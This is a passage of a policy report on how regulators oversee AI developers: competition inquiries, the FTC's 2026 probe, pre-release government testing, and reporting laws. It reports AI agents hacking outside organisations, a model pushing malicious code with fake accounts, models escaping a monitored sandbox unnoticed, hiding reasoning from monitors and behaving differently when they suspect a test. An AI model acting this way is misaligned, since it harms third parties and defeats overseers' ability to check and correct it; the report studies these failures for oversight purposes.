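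A study may end with recommendations to the government, promises from companies or no action. If the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of the market harms competition, it can also start a market investigation. Members of an independent panel run this second inquiry, normally within 18 months and at most within 24. If they find that competition has suffered, they can impose remedies even if no company has broken the law. The CMA then has six months, which it can extend to ten, to put the remedies into force. Remedies can include breaking up a company. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell three airports, including Gatwick and Stansted.

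The CMA's study of online platforms and digital advertising ran from July 2019 to July 2020 and met its deadline. It used the CMA's powers to obtain data on a week of search queries from Google and Microsoft's Bing, and found that Google received far more of the rare queries that help a search engine improve. Google had over 90% of UK search advertising, and Facebook had more than half of display advertising.

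At that point the CMA could have opened a market investigation, but recommended a new law instead. It thought a one-off order would work poorly in a fast-changing market, and wanted a regulator that could supervise the largest platforms continuously. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024. The new regime took effect in January 2025, and that October the CMA designated Google's search services under it, followed by Apple's and Google's mobile platforms.

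Designation allows the CMA to impose requirements on a company but does not itself change the company's conduct. The CMA proposed the first requirements for Google search only in January 2026. If the CMA had opened a market investigation in July 2020, it would have had to impose remedies by mid-2023, even with every extension, unless a company had delayed it in court. The October 2025 designations also left out Facebook's owner, Meta, one of the study's two main subjects. Search had changed by then, and the CMA included Google's AI-written search summaries in the designation but left out its Gemini assistant.

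The CMA was much quicker to examine foundation models. It opened an initial review in May 2023 and reported in September. It saved time partly by not issuing a formal market study notice, so it relied on information that companies and others volunteered. The review produced non-binding principles for keeping the market competitive. In an April 2024 update, the CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. It examined several such deals under merger law, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, but blocked none. It concluded that most of the deals it examined fell outside its merger powers.

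| Inquiry | Start | Report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, generic drugs | April 2001 (clearance) | July 2002 | Change in the law, December 2003 |
| FTC, social media | December 2020 | September 2024 | No case or rule clearly due to the study |
| FTC, AI partnerships | January 2024 | January 2025 | No known case or rule |
| FTC, chatbots | September 2025 | None found | Company changes and a state law, with other likely causes |
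| CMA, digital advertising | July 2019 | July 2020 | New law in May 2024, first designation in October 2025 |
| CMA, foundation models | May 2023 | September 2023 | Merger reviews that blocked no deal |
| CMA, retail banking investigation | November 2014 | August 2016 | Binding order in February 2017 |

Of the inquiries in the table, the generic drugs study and the banking investigation most clearly changed what companies had to do. Congress was ready to act on the drugs study, and the CMA could impose the banking remedy itself. The fastest report, on foundation models, changed little that outsiders can observe, so the table does not show that publishing quickly leads to results.

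### Open Banking: an inquiry that ended in a design mandate

The CMA opened its investigation of retail banking because customers rarely changed banks, even when they could save money by switching. It found that only about 3% of personal customers switched in a year. Comparing accounts was difficult because the cost of an account depends on how the customer uses it, particularly how often they are overdrawn. The customer's existing bank had that information in a form that competitors could not easily use.

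In August 2016 the CMA decided to make the nine largest current-account providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland share data through a common application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data from another's in a fixed format. A customer tells an authorised service, such as a budgeting app, which bank they use. The app sends them to the bank, where they log in and approve the request. The bank then gives the app a digital token that lets it read transactions or start a payment without seeing the customer's password. Earlier apps often asked customers for their passwords and copied the figures from the screen.

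This is a design mandate, because the banks had to add a particular feature. The CMA decided what they had to build and by when, but left the technical standard to specialists who could revise it. A working group of banks, technology firms and others, set up at the Treasury's request, had already published a framework in February 2016. The CMA's order of February 2017 required the nine banks to fund a new body, under a trustee whom the CMA approved, to develop the details.

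The banks had to launch the interface by 13 January 2018, but five of the nine needed extra time for at least some of their accounts. They added further functions in stages. In January 2023, more than eight years after the investigation began, the CMA announced that the programme was substantially complete and that six of the banks had finished everything.

The implementation body alone cost the nine banks well over £100 million in its first five years, and industry estimates of their total spending exceed £1 billion. The larger figure comes from the companies that had to pay, and probably includes some work they would have done anyway. European payment rules that took effect on the same day in January 2018 already required every bank to give authorised services access to payment accounts, though not through a common interface. After an independent investigation criticised the implementation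 body's governance in 2021, its trustee resigned.

Customers were slow to adopt Open Banking, which had about one million users in early 2020, two years after launch. The number passed ten million in July 2024 and reached about 15 million a year later. The order created a working product, which people use mostly for budgeting, accounting, credit checks and payments.

There is less evidence that it solved the original problem. The number of customers switching banks through the industry's official service has mostly stayed near a million a year, about the same as before the order. New app-based banks such as Monzo have taken customers from older banks, but they might have grown without the interface.

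AI regulators would find parts of the CMA's approach to banking hard to copy. The CMA knew which feature it wanted, a technical proposal already existed, and officials could check whether each bank's interface worked. Current accounts also change slowly enough that a standard can take several years to develop and still be useful.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers

The FTC chose to investigate AI safety incidents rather than study them. When it is looking into a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. Like a 6(b) order, a demand can require documents and written answers, but it can also require oral testimony. The nine-company limit does not apply, because the Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies. Recipients can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the FTC must go to court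 to enforce it.

*FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FTC began investigating in the summer of 2026 whether AI companies had broken the FTC Act. The exact start date is unclear. At the end of September, a senior official said that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened the investigation "a few weeks ago", but also that he had opened it before an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which more than 1,000 of its AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

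On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the demands seek documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas and their focus on possible consumer protection violations.

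The request for marketing materials probably reflects the limits of the FTC's authority. The agency has no general power over AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could allege deception.

Consumer law fits the incidents themselves less well, because the victims were often organisations that had bought nothing from the developer. In one case, an early Anthropic model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the incident in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

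An FTC official confirmed to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, that the investigation also covers METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. An outside evaluator's records could help officials check a developer's account, much as video exposed the gap in Cruise's crash report. However, developers may share less with evaluators if they expect the government to demand that information later.

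On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Taking testimony lets investigators separately question the people who made a decision, whereas in a 6(b) study one official swears to answers that lawyers have usually had weeks to prepare.

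Anthropic's objection appears in its prospectus, which became public the same day. The company warned investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It added that it might face enforcement that similar competitors would not. Curi suggests that the focus on Anthropic's executives appears to confirm this.

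The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. OpenAI received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic, and nobody outside the FTC knows how many people at other companies must testify. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus. But Ferguson co-chairs the president's AI task force while leading the FTC, which has lost much of its independence, so suspicion of unequal treatment is not unreasonable.

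By early December 2026, neither company was publicly known to have challenged the demands, and the FTC had announced no complaint or settlement. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Such changes are possible because FTC settlements sometimes impose requirements on a company's technology. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete algorithms it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

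The investigation could also end without any public account of what the FTC learned. The agency publishes a report after most 6(b) studies, but it need not publish one when it drops an investigation. In July 2023, it sent OpenAI an earlier demand of about 20 pages, asking about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and a leak of users' data. No public complaint or settlement is known to have followed.

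## Government access to AI models for testing

Officials can use document demands like the FTC's to learn what a developer knows about its model, but not to discover a danger the developer never looked for. They may find such a danger by running the model themselves. In the United States and the United Kingdom, most government testing depends on model access agreements, under which a developer lets a government body test a model, often before release. Developers enter these agreements voluntarily and can negotiate the terms, which limit what the testers can learn.

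### How the terms limit what testers learn

The model that testers receive may differ from the one the public will use. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers may get a checkpoint, a saved copy from an earlier stage. Later training can add abilities or change which requests the model refuses, and a test of the checkpoint will miss both. An agreement that covers only models close to release also leaves out models that a company already uses internally.

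Safeguards also affect test results. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. When a model refuses, testers can't tell whether it lacked the ability to help. To judge the risk, they need to measure both what the model can do without safeguards and how well the finished product resists misuse with them on. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards of its released models, so a high score doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could get the same help.

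Testers with little time tend to underestimate what a model can do. They have to write software that lets it use tools, try different instructions, and watch it work on tasks that can take hours. Time matters even more when they are trying to break its safeguards. In one comparison, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in minutes. Finding one for a next-generation model took them several hours, so a one-hour test would have made that model look secure.

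Internal documents help testers interpret their results. Training records might show that the model was trained on the test questions, or that it learned to leave anything a monitor would flag out of its written reasoning. Many companies show customers only a summary of that reasoning, so testers need permission to read the full text. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had about four weeks and could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered its questions about the model's training, but METR could not verify the answers.

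OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report, and readers cannot tell whether their review changed it. Government testers don't always publish everything either. In December 2026 AISI reported results for a model under the code name DERWENT without naming its developer, so customers and legislators could not connect the results to a product.

### Agreements in Britain and the United States

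Britain asked for access first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test new models before release, and the British government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Five months later, Politico reported that some of those developers had still not provided such access. Cooperation has since improved, and by the end of 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its access before release is still voluntary, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider the British government's role more institutionalised than the American one in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

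The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and feedback on safety. The government announced the agreements but did not publish their text, so outsiders don't know how they deal with checkpoints, internal documents or publication. The institute, now called CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to a political appointee. More developers have since agreed to share models with US agencies.

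### Executive Order 14409

The federal government became much more interested in testing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public for the time being. The company's own tests had shown the model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access.

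The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

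The window ends when the first trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no interval between that date and public release. Several news reports incorrectly describe the window as the last 30 days before public release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor.

The order's scope is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if its hacking capabilities fell below the threshold. Developers may also find it hard to plan, because the threshold is secret and the government has no deadline for deciding whether a model crosses it. Agencies only have to share their assessments "as appropriate", and WSGR Data Advisor predicts that this will leave developers little opportunity to challenge a designation.

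Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Section 3(c) does not change other legal powers. WSGR Data Advisor pointed out that the section does not address export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

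### The unpublished framework and the September accord

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

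Most of what is known about the framework comes from a White House meeting with more than ten companies on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials showed the details only to the companies attending. The framework covers closed models but not open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. This gap is significant because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, which makes testing it beforehand especially valuable. Those attending were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so calling the framework "final" may have been premature. Five Democratic senators had meanwhile asked the White House for its criteria.

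In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, still listed basic uncertainties about which models the framework covered and who could see it. It was also unclear whether developers that joined could share models with foreign governments. However, AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, so any restriction on sharing cannot be absolute.

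At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as intended), and to give the responsible staff enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. They also agreed to independent outside assessments and a board-level committee to review progress.

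The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

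In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. None of the four points, as Duball describes them, gives government testers access to a model. The companies will choose the auditors, though the auditors may well be competent.

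### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner argues in his Lawfare article that the administration has created a de facto licensing system, a case he makes more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

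Conner concludes that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its product is unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that secret criteria would let a president favour friendly companies or withhold early access from political opponents. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

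*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, shares the view of Conner's centre-left think tank. It presents the June restrictions as confirming an assessment made when Trump signed the order, that the order was a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Stratfor reports that OpenAI complied but did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

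Representative Don Beyer made almost the opposite complaint, saying that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Beyer is right about the text of the order, which lets a developer decline to take part. Conner describes what happened in June more accurately, although his evidence comes mainly from two companies over about four weeks. The June interventions delayed releases as a licence might, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a formal licensing law would normally include to protect companies and the public.

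The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside government can catch its mistakes. Mingyan Liu, a supporter of testing, suggests ways to make the process more credible in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

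Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the cost would be manageable because the centres already have government contracts. Those contracts also limit the reform, because the centres would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and also oversees the NSA.

In May, before Trump signed the order, Lyons (2026) argued against mandatory vetting in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. A drug has fixed chemical properties, so regulators can measure its risks, but a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even its developer can't predict all its failures. Lyons argues that a government certificate would therefore give a false sense of security. Compliance costs would also burden start-ups more than established companies, which might welcome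 a barrier to new competitors.

His argument works better against certifying a model as safe than against testing it for a particular ability. A benchmark can show that a model is able to break into a certain kind of system, even if nobody can list everything else it might do. His point about competition is stronger, since a month's delay and the need for staff with security clearances would burden a large company less than a small one.

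Lyons would rely on companies' reputations, lawsuits and standards that emerge from experience. He notes that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos and held the model back without a government order. Later events have been less favourable to his view. Duball relays a New York Times report that staff concerns about cybersecurity at OpenAI went unheeded for months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. The lawsuit that followed came after the damage had been done.

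### What the tests have found

The American and British institutes ran their first joint tests in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. A month later the institutes tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of a set of cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they used for comparison.

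Testing led to a definite improvement in 2025, when CAISSI, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. That is a better result than most of the FTC's studies have produced, but the flaws were easy to fix and OpenAI had strong reasons to fix them.

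UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Staff had given the agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters off. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The 10 runs came from one challenge and several models, so the 8% figure isn't a rate for any single model or for ordinary use.

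In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the challenge in simulation to find out why the model had done this (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

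Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real.

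Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Only an improvement from better training would be likely to carry over to real use.

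On 2 December AISI published further results from its tests of models before release. In May it had warned, in a study drawing on 25 expert interviews, that AI systems might become harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) now find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

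*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. When a model can do this much without written reasoning, testers have less to read, so access to its reasoning becomes less useful.

In another experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes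 that required the most complex actions.

### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Anthropic had reported a figure of about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figures come from different tests, so they don't measure how fast such suspicion is growing.

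Suspicion weakens the evidence because testers want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently. The rate of bad behaviour in a test is:

rate in test = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *a* is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test (*a* = 0) but does so 10% of the time otherwise (*b* = 10%). If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of all test runs. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave there in 9.5% of cases, more than twenty times as often.

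Testers could look only at the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, but that would leave just 40 of the 1,000. They would also have to assume that the model writes down its suspicions, which is less certain now that models can do more reasoning without writing it out.

The 96% figure counts all runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, not only those in which it concluded that it was. It also doesn't show that the model then changed its behaviour. Other evidence suggests that models sometimes behave differently in these circumstances. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some settings.

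A test might also overstate how dangerous a model would be if it recognised its targets as real. Mythos 5 often attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated. Tests of ability are more reliable, because a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can. A poor score is less conclusive, since a model that suspects it is being tested might hold back.

Better access would help with some of this. Anthropic's experiment required access to the model's internal workings, which testers don't have if they can only send it questions. More realistic tasks would help too, but they are also riskier, as AISI learned in July. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. The 2024 US agreements allow for testing after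 release, but the access period in Executive Order 14409 ends before even the trusted partners start using the model.

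## Reporting duties written for AI developers

Under a model access agreement, a developer can decline to share its model or negotiate what testers see. Legislators can remove that choice by making reports compulsory. The US government first tried this in 2023 under a defence statute, and California, New York and the EU have since passed laws written specifically for AI developers.

### The Defense Production Act scheme

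The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry in the interests of "national defense". Congress has repeatedly widened that term, which now includes critical infrastructure and homeland security. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to order the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large models. They had to describe their training plans, their red-team results and how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft.

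The department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed selected companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Bullock (2024) explains how the rule would have worked in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Each quarter, a company would have to tell the bureau if it planned a sufficiently large training run within the next six months, or planned to build or acquire a large computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 7 days to answer any requests for clarification.

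The bureau had to ask about red-team results and the security of model weights, but it could add any other question. Officials who did not yet know what to ask could therefore start with a broad question and use the answer to ask a better one. They would also have learned about a model before the company trained it.

Critics said Biden was misusing an emergency law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Act should not apply to matters outside defence production in peacetime. Earlier administrations had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, including one of AI in 1994. Bullock thought a legal challenge would probably fail because the law's text is so broad. He expected none, since the companies with the best grounds to sue had not objected in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted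 the bureau to keep to standardised questions about national security. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the institute that published Bullock's article, also found the legal objections dubious. Its greater concern was the use of the Act for indefinite reporting in peacetime, which it called unusual and a possible case of executive overreach.

No court settled the question. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the bureau never adopted the rule. The scheme rested on a broad statute and met little resistance from the companies it covered, but it lasted only as long as the president wanted it. The 2024 survey is not known to have changed any company's conduct, so there is almost no track record to judge.

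### Who has to report

The later laws also use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which companies to cover. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use.

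California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops that ban, follows California's approach and uses the same thresholds. It takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

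The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, with lighter duties for many open-source models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings further duties, and its maker must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. This is useful because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a company may find a way to get the same abilities with less of it. The American laws have no equivalent, and a start-up with a very capable model but little revenue has to give California only a basic report on the model.

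### What the public sees and what only officials see

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, how it secures its model weights and whether it uses outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

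The law lets the company decide most of what its framework says but requires it to follow what it has published. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Precise promises therefore make a company easier to prosecute than vague ones do, which gives lawyers a reason to favour vague wording.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other alleged violation of the law.

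Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office also receives incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year. In New York, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and tell that office who owns them.

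The EU requires less public disclosure and more private reporting to regulators. Developers must keep technical documentation on a model's design, training and energy use, and provide it when the AI Office asks. They must also publish a summary of the training data that names the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. A voluntary code of practice adds detail for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

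| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same | All makers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Largely the same | Summary of training data |
| Officials only | Risks from internal use, incident reports | Largely the same, plus ownership | Technical documentation, incident reports, and reports under the code |
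| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a large company, the EU's penalties can be far higher than California's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns the amount of California's maximum penalty in less than half an hour, although penalties for separate violations can add up. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

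### Which incidents the states count

A short reporting deadline achieves little if few events count as incidents. California recognises four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

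According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no AI breakout so far has clearly met that standard. From the start of 2027, New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. No federal statute clearly requires a report either. A model could therefore break into several companies without triggering a duty to tell any American regulator.

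Companies disclosed incidents unevenly when they had no clear duty to report them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. But OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR investigate it.

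### The European Commission's powers and their first use

Besides receiving reports, the Commission can demand documents and information from a company, and fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can demand access to the model through its interface, or to its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

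In its August requests, the Commission asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because officials were already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a second request and then a fine.

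Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, Mätzler notes, so it does not have to rely only on what companies tell it.

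The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, the trend AISI described in December.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not evaluated a model under its new powers or fined a developer. Four months is a short time for such an inquiry, and FTC studies usually take longer, but so far the evidence shows only that the Commission can make large developers answer questions.

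### Does EU law cover an escape during testing?

The planned investigations face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all.

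Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't cover development and testing. He said that legislators never envisaged rogue agents, and that it would be a stretch to say a developer had put an escaped agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny, which summarises the exchange, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

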